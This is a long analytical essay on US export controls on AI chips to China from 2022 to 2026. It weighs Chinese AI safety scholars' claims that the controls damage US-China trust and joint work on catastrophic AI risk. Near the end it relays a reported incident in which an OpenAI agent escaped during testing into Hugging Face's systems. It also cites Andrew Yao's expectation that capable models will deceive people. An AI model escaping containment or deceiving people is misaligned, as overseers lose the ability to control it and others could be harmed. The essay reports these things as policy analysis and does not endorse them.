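# Chinese AI safety scholars on US chip export controls and cooperation against catastrophic AI risk

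## The chip controls, the Chinese researchers and their institutions

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Under these export controls, sellers need a US government licence, which the government often refuses. The controls affect AI because developers need huge amounts of processing power, or compute, to train and run large models, and much of it comes from chips that a few companies design, especially California-based Nvidia. Frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, needs the most compute.

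US officials defend the controls mainly on military grounds, but some supporters also argue that they make AI safer. Several Chinese researchers reject the safety argument, though they take seriously the risk of catastrophic harm from AI, for instance through biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. They think the controls damage the trust, communication channels and shared testing that the two countries need to reduce that risk together. How much weight their objection deserves depends partly on what Washington restricted and partly on who is objecting.

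### The chip rules, 2022 to 2025

Before 2022, the US government mostly targeted particular Chinese companies, such as Huawei. It put them on the Entity List, a list of organisations to which nobody may export controlled goods and technology without a licence. On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, shifted to restricting whole classes of technology for all of China.

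The day's press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), lists nine changes. Exporters now needed a licence to send China chips above a set level of performance or computers containing them, to supply certain goods bound for a Chinese supercomputer, or to equip Chinese factories that make advanced chips. For logic chips (the kind that calculate), "advanced" meant roughly the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and newer. Americans also needed permission to help such factories develop or produce chips. The bureau extended its authority to some chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so that manufacturers outside the United States could not supply them to China instead. The limits on the chips themselves took effect on 21 October.

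The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set a "presumption of denial" for most licence applications to sell these chips to China, which means that refusal is the default and the applicant has to argue for an exception. Some lawyers regard that standard as "effectively barring" exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

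The rule covered Nvidia's two leading AI chips, the A100 and the H100. It identified restricted chips partly by interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

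BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped the interconnect test, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) explains. A chip now needed a licence if it passed either the old threshold for total performance or a new one for performance density, which is roughly processing power per unit of chip area. The new threshold was meant to stop designers from using smaller chips to stay below the old one. BIS also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, so a Chinese firm could not avoid the controls by buying through a foreign subsidiary. For chips just below the thresholds, sellers had to notify the government and wait up to 25 days for an answer. The rule took effect on 17 November according to the legal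 text from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), which takes precedence over the press release's date of 16 November.

Nvidia again redesigned its chip for China. The new chip, the H20, had fewer processing cores than the H100 but kept fast memory, which made it better suited to inference (running a finished model) than to training a new model.

On 2 December 2024, BIS issued its next big package, aimed at China's ability to make its own advanced chips. It put new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software tool and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration announced a plan to require licences for exporting advanced chips to most of the world, so that Chinese firms could not get them through third countries. The Trump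 administration scrapped the plan that May.

By then the H20 had become the test of how firmly the new administration would hold to chip denial, the policy of keeping advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers to slow Chinese AI. On 9 April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April they told it that the requirement would last indefinitely. They cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to a securities filing quoted by TipRanks, a financial news site. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for surplus H20 stock and purchase commitments.

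Three months later Washington reversed the policy. Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences, in a post that Fortune (2025) dated to Monday 14 July. Officials began to review applications later that month and issued some licences in August. But on 27 August Nvidia told investors in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that it had not shipped any H20s under those licences. The terms were still unsettled. Fortune (2025) reported the next day that Washington expected 15 per cent of H20 revenue but had not published a regulation requiring it. Beijing was also reluctant to accept the chips. China's internet regulator raised security concerns about the H20 after Washington approved it, and in September it effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

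During the same months, the two governments openly traded controls for concessions. In May 2025 BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China, then dropped the requirement in July after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. Making movement on one issue depend on movement on another is called linkage. The Congressional Research Service reports that this made some former US officials uncomfortable, because Washington had previously refused to bargain with China over security controls. Anyone who now proposes trading chips for safety commitments can cite the deal as a precedent, although China's concession was on magnets, not safety.

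The controls have since continued to loosen in some ways and tighten in others. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to export the stronger H200 chip to China case by case. But by November Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips there, Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. By then BIS had also added a licence requirement for five other countries, aimed at stopping Chinese developers from using data centres abroad (*US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips*, 2026).

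### The safety case for slowing China

In 2022 and 2023, BIS justified the controls by citing nuclear and missile design, military decision-making, autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. None of its reasons concerned AI safety in the sense that safety researchers mean. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), published that December, came closest. It warned that advanced models could make it easier to develop cyberweapons or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This warning was about what an adversary might do with a working model, and the document did not mention that a developer might lose control of one.

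Supporters of the controls argue that slowing Chinese progress leaves more time to make AI safe. Compute is a main ingredient of frontier AI, so with fewer good chips China reaches each level of capability later. That widens the lead, the time by which US frontier models are ahead of Chinese ones. Nobody yet has reliable methods for controlling systems much more capable than today's, and developing them takes time. A developer with rivals a few weeks behind can hardly hold back a model for further tests without being overtaken, whereas one with a lead of a year or more can use part of it for safety work and still be first. The argument assumes that the controls do slow China and that American companies will use the extra time for safety instead of simply moving faster. Both assumptions are open to doubt, even apart from any objections by Chinese scholars.

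In December 2024, BIS named two primary objectives for the controls. The first began "Slowing the PRC's development of advanced AI" and went on to specify AI that could change warfare. The second was to impair the growth of a Chinese chip industry. American officials regard this as a narrow security policy, but the wording also fits the containment reading, the view that the United States uses chip controls and talk of safety to hold back China's development. A Chinese reader can reach that view from the official text without suspecting hidden motives.

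### The researchers

Most of the Chinese researchers in this debate work at or near Tsinghua University in Beijing. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) give the fullest account of them in English in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources. They point out that academics in China are often the main route by which policy ideas reach the leadership, and that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials. A Tsinghua professor is therefore closer to the government than an American professor might be, but does not speak for it.

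Xue Lan is the clearest example. He is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which makes recommendations on Chinese AI policy, studies how other countries govern AI and runs international conferences. He also directs the National Expert Committee on New Generation AI Governance and convenes a panel on public administration for the State Council, China's cabinet, according to Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026). In 2021, while he was chair, the expert committee published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. He has also publicly expressed concern about catastrophic risk. He co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and by mid-2025 he had signed two of the three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

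Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) approaches AI as a matter of diplomacy. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads it. Xiao Qian is its deputy director, and Sun Chenghao is a fellow who works on US–China relations. The centre has long held discussions on AI and national security with American think tanks. Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1, talks between experts only Track 2, and talks that mix the two Track 1.5. A meeting between a former vice minister and American scholars is formally Track 2, but both sides can assume that what they say may reach Beijing, which is much of the reason for holding it. Xiao wrote in April 2025 that the United States and China should rebuild trust in order to "address the existential risks of AI". She is a specialist in security policy, and the statement does not rest on technical work of her own.

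Andrew Yao is the only person in China to hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. At Tsinghua he heads a newer College of AI and an institute whose undergraduate class has supplied many of the country's leading AI start-ups. He holds no relevant government post, but Xi Jinping has publicly praised his scientific work in a letter. Yao is a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and he says the same things in China as abroad. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and told the audience, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

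Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. That year he also signed the statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco and an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. On a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. These remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. MIRI compiled the memo to show that China wants to coordinate, so the selection is skewed toward that view, but the statements are public and specific.

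Zeng also sits on the national expert committee and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI, which serves the city government much as a national AI safety institute serves a country. It seems to evaluate Chinese models. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The most relevant evaluations here look for dangerous abilities. For example, the British institute set out to test whether a language model makes it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack. Such a test requires access to the model and some knowledge of the weapon or attack, so the people who run it handle sensitive material.

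Outside the universities, Brian Tse runs Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation that he founded. Concordia convenes discussions on AI safety in China and publishes an online collection of Chinese experts' statements on AI risk. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, joined the writing team of the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific review led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Concordia is not a government body, but like any policy organisation in Beijing, it needs official tolerance. Its daily work deals more directly with catastrophic risk than that of any of the university centres.

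Fudan University, a public university in Shanghai, has its own policy centre, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. The centre's website includes a profile of Xue Lan, so the Shanghai and Beijing circles evidently overlap. However, the signatures and warnings in the profile's background are Xue's and aren't evidence of what the centre's own scholars think about catastrophic risk.

### CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the safety institutes

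In late 2023 Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test frontier models and study their risks. Several Chinese groups then competed to become China's equivalent. The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. (MIRI dates its founding to June 2025, but Carnegie describes the February launch in detail.) Xue, Yao and Zeng are among its leaders. Fu Ying announced it in Paris and in a Hong Kong newspaper, though she does not appear on its website.

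CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions. When Singer and colleagues examined it in mid-2025, they found no separate staff, research teams or budget, while the British institute had more than 100 staff and about £50 million a year. CnAISDA's main job was to represent China to other countries' institutes and to advise the Chinese government. Its website existed only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order.

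Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support. The Carnegie authors find this credible but could not establish which ministry stood behind the association, and they suspect that China's leadership backed it mostly to gain a seat in global discussions. They describe people who worry about catastrophic risk as a minority in Chinese AI policy, which puts growth first. Still, at its launch CnAISDA circulated a document urging scientists and governments to agree on red lines, and on thresholds that would give early warning when an AI system might cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival. The leadership's language has since moved in the same direction. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that countries must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control".

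CnAISDA does not test models itself, but several members do, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Some of their evaluations check for output that embarrasses the Chinese state, and others check for what a Western institute would look for, such as advice on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of these evaluations is not always clear. The Shanghai laboratory is among the most active in the country in safety research, but BAAI has not become a major producer of it, even though its chairman, Huang Tiejun, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in a newsletter on Chinese AI. BAAI is one of the members best placed to work with foreign testers, but it is on the US Entity List and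 therefore subject to American export controls.

Logogram offers a sensible rule for judging whether these scholars mean what they say. Prominent figures in China avoid contradicting the party and sometimes repeat a message on instruction, but they have considerable room to speak their minds where the leadership has not settled its view. By that test, their warnings about extinction are fairly good evidence of sincere worry, since for years nobody in power required them. Many of the warnings about AI also come from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences, which would make little sense if the aim were to fool foreigners. Their criticism of American chip controls is weaker evidence of what they believe. Beijing opposes the controls and has retaliated against them, so a Chinese scholar who attacks them risks nothing at home, and one who privately thought them useful for safety would have strong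 reason to keep quiet. Outsiders can therefore learn little from the fact that these scholars object, and have to judge the objections by the reasons given.

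## What the Chinese scholars claim, and how strongly

Few of these scholars have argued publicly that the chip controls themselves make AI more dangerous. Brian Tse comes closest. Fu Ying and Xiao Qian complain about American technology restrictions more broadly, while Xue Lan and several others blame geopolitical rivalry without mentioning chips. None of them sets out the whole argument in one place, so a reader has to piece it together from remarks made to different audiences.

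### Fu, Tse and Xiao on American restrictions

Fu spoke on 10 February 2025 at a Paris forum held by the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, during the AI Action Summit, according to CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) wrote that years of American efforts to block China's technological progress were "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation". She listed geopolitical interference as a third kind of AI safety concern, alongside the risks of present applications and those of future systems. She also recalled telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that if countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". The article does not mention chips. Export controls were an obvious example of what she had in mind, but her complaint covers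 American technology policy as a whole.

Tse was more specific in a late September 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI. Asked whether people in China worried about secret American AI projects as Americans worry about secret Chinese ones, he said he did not think there was "as much fear and paranoia" in China, then brought up export controls himself. He said Chinese industry regards them as a clear attempt to stifle China's progress and keep the United States on top, and that this had created "a sense of resentment". He added that much computing power goes to civilian uses such as medical diagnosis, so the controls could make life worse for ordinary Chinese people. He also thought they hindered work on shared concerns, including the risks of advanced AI. He called this "perhaps one of the most significant issues" standing in the way of common ground, "at least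 from the Chinese perspective".

This is the clearest statement of the argument by anyone whose main job is AI safety, and it comes with several hedges. Tse was describing how an industry feels, and he gave no example of a meeting cancelled or a test abandoned because of the controls. In an article for Time magazine, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse (2025) opened with two complaints other than chip controls: that Americans use China's supposed indifference to safety as an excuse to race, and that the two governments had not met to discuss AI risks since May 2024.

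Xiao has the longest public record. In the Brookings Institution's webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), held on 10 January 2025, she discussed the Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security that her centre and Brookings, a Washington think tank, had run since October 2019. She said new sanctions sometimes made it harder to hold the talks, "but we still keep working hard". She was referring to sanctions in general. The dialogue dealt mostly with military AI, and the two teams had by then met 11 times and published a shared glossary of AI terms. Xiao thought they had achieved their original aims, though tension between the governments had limited their progress.

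Her articles in 2026 moved from the practical difficulty of meeting to how Washington thinks about safety. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (South China Morning Post, 22 April), Xiao (2026) argued that American talk of AI safety had become "increasingly fused with national security considerations" and warned that security narratives could turn into "tools of exclusion". Her main example was the American campaign against distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. She mentioned outside controls on technology near the end, and conceded that they were also speeding up Chinese innovation.

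Three weeks later, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, Xiao's *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) listed export controls among the policies that Washington increasingly justifies by national security. Xiao feared that AI governance would become entirely a matter of geopolitical confrontation. If each side treats the other's advances as its own losses, she reasoned, politicians will find it hardest to cooperate on safety when they most need to. She also reported that Chinese and American experts were "still talking to each other seriously about AI risks".

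Xiao (2026) criticised both governments in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published on 3 September with official talks due to restart. She wrote that Washington said it wanted to discuss shared risks from frontier AI while it expanded sanctions and export controls against Chinese developers. Beijing asked for substantive technical engagement but "has yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda", which left the Americans to set most of the terms. She considered the obstacles "less technical than political" because experts already discussed many of the issues. Official progress would need "a minimum level of mutual confidence", she argued, and she advised against new restrictions just before a meeting but did not ask Washington to lift existing ones.

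Three research assistants at Fudan's policy centre, Zhang Ao, Yu Yue and Li Ziyi, make the most pointed statement about chips. Their analysis of the Beijing summit, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), calls chips the most consequential and "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI talks. On that view, Chinese officials would judge an American offer on safety partly by what Washington does about chips. Yet the three also wrote that cooperation in specific areas remained possible, though conditions for comprehensive cooperation were poor. They expected gradual talks on chips and no sweeping relaxation of export controls. The centre's senior scholars may not share these junior researchers' view.

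### Scholars who blame rivalry without naming chips

Xue Lan had a good opportunity to criticize the export controls before an American audience and did not take it. He and Zeng Yi joined Bernie Sanders's panel in the US Capitol by video link on 29 April 2026, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports. When Sanders asked whether the world had come together to address the threat from AI, Xue said it had not done so effectively enough. He gave three reasons, in this order: people are uncertain about the risks, technology changes faster than governance, and the geopolitical situation keeps the major AI countries from designing guardrails together.

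Sanders then reminded Xue that he had once called geopolitical rivalry "the big elephant in the room" and asked how the countries could cooperate despite it. According to *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), an account published by Xue's institute, I-AIIG, Xue began by rejecting the idea of a US–China AI race. He suggested joint work on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols because, he said, "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." He also wanted the two countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI, but neither he nor Sanders mentioned chips.

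He was no more explicit at home. In late July 2026 he told People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that loss of control was the most worrying type of AI risk and that humans must keep ultimate control (translated in the newsletter Pekingnology, 2026). His only comment on the United States was that there was "little reason to expect more from it" on governance at present. A speech published the same week, in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), describes chips as the bottom layer of AI infrastructure and names Nvidia and Huawei among the competitors there, but contains no complaint about export controls.

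Zeng told Sanders that nobody may ever be able to prove an AI system completely safe, and that scientists should speak independently of commercial interests. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* collects everything he said that evening, and none of it is about chips. Andrew Yao's warnings are about the models themselves. For example, he expects sufficiently intelligent ones to deceive people. Both men fear extinction, but we can't infer from that whether either opposes the US export controls.

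Sun Chenghao also explains the difficulty of cooperation without citing export controls. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (14 May 2026), Sun attributes it to the sensitivity of nuclear weapons, problems of verification and "persistent deficits in strategic trust". China-US Focus' summary of a January 2026 video interview, *AI Competition and Consensus*, mentions "concerns over technology controls" but does not connect them to safety work.

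Sun may have gone further in a podcast that his centre released on 15 May. Xiao hosted the episode, and the guests also included Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan. A segment of about two and a half minutes is headed "Shared U.S.-China AI risks under the shadow of chip export controls", which suggests that the producers saw a connection. The notes for CISS's *Between Rivalry and Risks* (2026) give only that heading and don't report what Sun or Jiang said. CISS's notes to the next episode also put "expanding controls, and insufficient mutual trust" side by side without stating that one causes the other.

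In a 14 May essay, Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan centre, gives a more general reason why rivalry might undermine safety. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the essay. Cai argued that the harder each country looks for security in technological advantage, the less secure both may become, unless they agree on shared guardrails. She wanted them to exchange incident reports and evaluation methods. But she said China would not let the United States alone define the framework for assessing risk, and that neither side should use AI security as "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI. Her reasoning could apply to chip denial, though she does not make that connection in Concordia's summary.

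### Three strengths of claim

These statements support conclusions that vary widely in strength. The mildest is that the controls add to mistrust and make cooperation harder. Xiao holds this view, and Fu holds a harsher version about American technology policy as a whole. The Fudan research assistants belong with them, since they treat chips as a test of good faith but think some cooperation can go ahead anyway.

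Of the people discussed here, only Tse clearly made the stronger claim that the controls are a main obstacle, and he qualified it with "perhaps". Xue didn't rank anything by importance on Capitol Hill, but he also didn't mention chip controls when a US senator asked him directly about rivalry, and he probably would have if he considered them the central problem.

None of these scholars makes the stronger claim that cooperation is impossible while the controls last. Fu comes nearest when she writes that few people see much promise in cooperation, but she was describing a mood and went on to argue for cooperating. Xiao's record contradicts the claim, since she has helped run a dialogue through seven years of tightening restrictions. The title of her September article includes the words "Despite Mutual Distrust". Western critics who present the Chinese position as "no safety without chips" are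 therefore answering a claim that these scholars have not made, though Chinese officials may make it in negotiations.

### The argument in four premises

A reader can combine the various remarks into a single argument against chip denial:

1. One country acting alone cannot sufficiently reduce some of the catastrophic risks from AI.
2. For joint action on those risks, the United States and China need some trust, working channels of communication and shared evaluation of models.
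3. Chip denial damages that trust, those channels and that evaluation work.
4. The damage raises catastrophic risk by more than the time gained from slowing China lowers it.

If all four premises are true, chip denial makes a catastrophe more likely on balance. Without premise 4, the argument shows only that the policy harms safety in some way. A supporter of the controls could accept that and still think their benefits outweigh the harm.

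The scholars give the premises very unequal attention. Xiao, Xue and Sun all assert the first. Xiao also supplies much of the second, because she wants a joint technical working group, emergency contact points and protected places for experts to meet. Fu, Tse and Xiao each support part of the third, mostly the part about trust. None of them makes the comparison in premise 4, but Tse's remarks bear on it indirectly. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the controls had spurred China's own chip industry and that Huawei could make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. If he is right, the controls gain little time.

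Premise 2 is ambiguous about how much the countries need trust to cooperate. If they cannot cooperate at all without it, anything that damages trust is serious. But the Brookings participants agreed on definitions even though they began when trust was very low. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue on the American side, credited private meetings, shared dinners and written memos with building trust among the participants while relations between their governments got worse. A new chip rule may leave that personal trust intact but may end a government's willingness to let outsiders test its companies' models.

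### Which risks need both countries?

The first premise is the least controversial of the four. American practitioners who met Chinese counterparts in Shanghai and Beijing before the May summit wrote, in almost the same words as Xiao, that "AI presents risks neither country can manage alone" (Institute for Security and Technology, *Ahead of Beijing*). But a breakdown by type of risk shows that the phrase covers a good deal that one country could do by itself.

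| Risk | What one country can do alone | What depends on the other |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over nuclear launch decisions | Keep humans in charge of its own weapons | Who controls the other country's weapons |
| A developer loses control of a model | Test and contain models at home | Failures abroad that spread, and the pressure to race |
| Terrorists or criminals misuse a model | Put safeguards on its own models and protect its own networks and laboratories | Safeguards on foreign models that anyone can download |
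| One government mistakes an AI accident for an attack | Prevent accidents in its own systems | A quick and believable explanation from the other government |
| AI harms children or workers | Nearly everything | Very little |

The nuclear case is the only one on which the two governments have reached an agreement. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, not whether to follow the policy. Each had concluded for its own reasons that the restraint was sensible. So the best-known success of US–China cooperation on AI consisted largely of decisions each country could have made alone. There was some value in each learning that its rival had made the same choice, but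 the agreement did not require either side to trust the other to give something up.

Much the same is true of losing control of a model. No government wants this to happen in its own laboratories, and either can require its own companies to test their models and contain them. Safety researchers in one country can also use methods published in the other without a treaty. But a country cannot protect itself alone from a failure elsewhere, and it may find it hard to slow down while rivals abroad do not. Meserole said at the Brookings event that if each side believes the other doesn't understand how AI systems fail and is taking few precautions, each has a reason to cut corners too. He thought the early memos, in which both teams wrote down their understanding of these failures, had weakened that reason. The two sides could do this by talking, without inspecting each other's models.

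Misuse gives the premise more support. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. An American company can train its own model to refuse questions about biological weapons, but it cannot control what a downloaded Chinese model will answer. (Chinese regulators have the same problem with open American models.) The United States could still reduce the danger by defending likely targets, and chip denial is itself one country's attempt at prevention, though it has not worked well so far. The Fudan authors cite Stanford University's finding that in March 2026 the top American model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent on Arena, a popular ranking. Arena does not measure dangerous abilities, but such a small gap makes it doubtful that safeguards on American models alone would be enough.

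Even here, the United States needs China to act, but some of the benefit can come without cooperation between them. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that one version of a Chinese model refused around 11 per cent of harmful biological questions, while a later version refused about the median share for the models that Concordia tracks. He also said that a Chinese standards body had recommended removing hazardous knowledge from training data, an idea that the British institute's researchers had also studied. A Chinese company or regulator can take such steps because it wants to avoid a disaster at home. Cooperation could spread good methods faster and help each side check that the other's safeguards work.

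In her September article, Xiao describes an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. She takes this as evidence that international cooperation is important. But anyone can use an open model without asking its maker, so the incident is better evidence of the value of open publication than of dialogue between governments.

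The clearest case for the first premise is an accident that looks like an attack, a danger Xiao raised in both May and September. If a fault caused an autonomous Chinese program to damage an American power grid, officials in Washington would have little time to work out whether Beijing intended it. Chinese officials could not settle the question on their own by improving their software afterwards. They would need to reach the Americans at once, and the Americans would need some reason to believe them. This is a fairly modest kind of cooperation, and Xiao proposes starting with designated contact points between agencies.

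The premise also assumes that the risks are real, which not every Chinese participant in these dialogues fully accepts. At the Brookings webinar in January 2025, Lu Chuanying, a security scholar from Shanghai, doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every area. Xiao said that Chinese experts were fiercely debating the question. By September 2026 she could point to the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai speaking openly about it. Lu's doubts matter less for biological misuse or a misread cyber incident, since neither requires AGI.

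The first premise therefore holds in a limited form. Each country most needs the other when people must interpret an incident quickly or when dangerous models cross borders freely. The need is weaker for human control of weapons and for much of the work of keeping models under control, where each government can do a lot at home. If fewer risks require joint action, chip denial can do less harm by obstructing it.

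### Do these scholars speak for Beijing, or for chip buyers?

Some critics would dismiss the scholars' premises without testing them, because they distrust the scholars. The Chinese government had made the same complaint about American restrictions before most of these statements. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* recounts that the Chinese side objected strongly to the restrictions, including those on chips, when the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Xue can stay close to the official line when he speaks at home, as he did in an interview with People's Daily in which he praised Xi's "vision and foresight".

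They also have professional reasons to favour dialogue. Singer and colleagues attribute the founding of CnAISDA to years of positioning by policy entrepreneurs, including Fu, Yao and Xue. A centre that exists partly to talk to Americans gains standing when the talks matter. This incentive doesn't make anyone insincere, and plenty of American think tanks share it, but it is a reason to expect such people to overestimate what dialogue can do.

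The best evidence that these scholars are not reciting a state position is how much they differ. Scholars under instruction to attack chip controls would presumably have used the Capitol Hill panel to do it, and Xue and Zeng did not. Xiao criticised her own government in September for having no public agenda. Tse runs an organisation that the Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* calls independent, and he is an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a Western research group. This evidence is not conclusive, since a guest of an American senator might avoid discussing chips out of tact, and Xiao's criticism was mild enough to be safe. But it fits a coordinated campaign less well than it fits scholars who share their government's irritation and have their own views.

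Some Americans, who have no need to please Chinese officials, make the same argument. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, responding to the AI company Anthropic's proposal for tighter controls. He wrote that a strategy that presents Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations called the controls "an act of aggression". Participants from both countries in a dialogue convened by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) also acknowledged harm from export controls, but they meant harm to business, which is weak support for a claim about safety.

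Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden administration, has a more serious version of the suspicion that the scholars simply want chips. He thinks China sees America's interest in safety talks as a chance to extract concessions and close the gap in AI. The Fudan article gives him some support, because once chips become the test of sincerity, Washington can pass only by loosening its rules. Tse's point about medical diagnosis also helps McGuire's case. It is a reasonable complaint about development but has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, which suggests that some of the resentment is about losing the benefits of AI.

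But China has not acted as though it simply wants American chips. Beijing turned against two of Nvidia's chips for China in 2025, and Tse said that regulators suspected the H20 of containing tools for remote tracking or shutdown. Around the May 2026 summit, Washington reportedly approved sales of up to 75,000 H200 chips each to about ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had delivered none by the time the Fudan authors wrote. They attribute this partly to American conditions and partly to Beijing's reluctance to depend on a supply that Washington can cut off. China might want unconditional access while refusing access on American terms, so McGuire could still be right about its aims in negotiations. It is harder to believe that the scholars are interested in safety only as a way to get chips that their government has discouraged companies from buying.

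Bad motives would not refute premise 3. If Chinese officials resent the controls for purely commercial reasons and refuse to share safety information as a result, the refusal does as much damage as one on principle. It matters more whether they can't easily set the resentment aside or are using it as a bargaining position that they could abandon at will. If they can't easily set it aside, the controls do real harm, which Washington should take into account. If it is a bargaining position, Beijing is choosing to do the harm, and a concession on chips might teach it to do so again. Tse's interview fits either reading, because he described a feeling in Chinese industry and did not say what Chinese officials would do if the controls stayed in place and the Americans offered to cooperate on safety anyway.

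## Does denying chips reduce trust?

Resentment is different from distrust. A Chinese official can resent the chip controls and still expect Washington to honour an agreement, while a colleague who hardly cares about chips may think American talk of AI safety is a trick. Judging the scholars' third premise, that denying chips damages trust, requires first deciding whether "trust" means believing that Washington will honour an agreement or believing that American concern about AI safety is sincere.

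### Goodwill, reliability and sincerity

"Trust" can mean goodwill, the belief that another government does not wish your country harm. It can also mean reliability, the confidence that a government will keep a specific agreement. In arguments about AI, it often means sincerity, the belief that officials who talk about catastrophic risk are worried about it and are not using it to gain something else. It is easy to hold one of these beliefs without the others. Washington and Moscow signed nuclear arms treaties during the Cold War with very little goodwill, because each could count the other's missiles by satellite and so had grounds to expect compliance.

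Chip denial most obviously harms goodwill, since slowing Chinese AI is one of its stated aims. But much of that harm may already be done. Someone who concluded in October 2022 that the controls were meant to contain China learns little from the next rule. For the same reason, loosening the controls may not restore goodwill quickly. When Washington began to license some chips in 2026, three researchers at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance saw no softening and described the licences as a compromise between America's wish to keep the Chinese market and its wish to deny China a stable source of advanced computing power.

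An export control does not by itself make the US unreliable, because Washington never agreed to sell China its best chips. Frequent rule changes do more damage to trust in US reliability, and a harsh rule that stayed the same for ten years would probably do less harm than a mild one that changed every few months. Any Chinese company that had planned a data centre around the H20 in 2025 saw Washington block the chip in April, although Nvidia had designed it to comply with the rules, and allow it again in July. A safety agreement would involve different officials and subjects, but Chinese negotiators can only judge Washington by its record.

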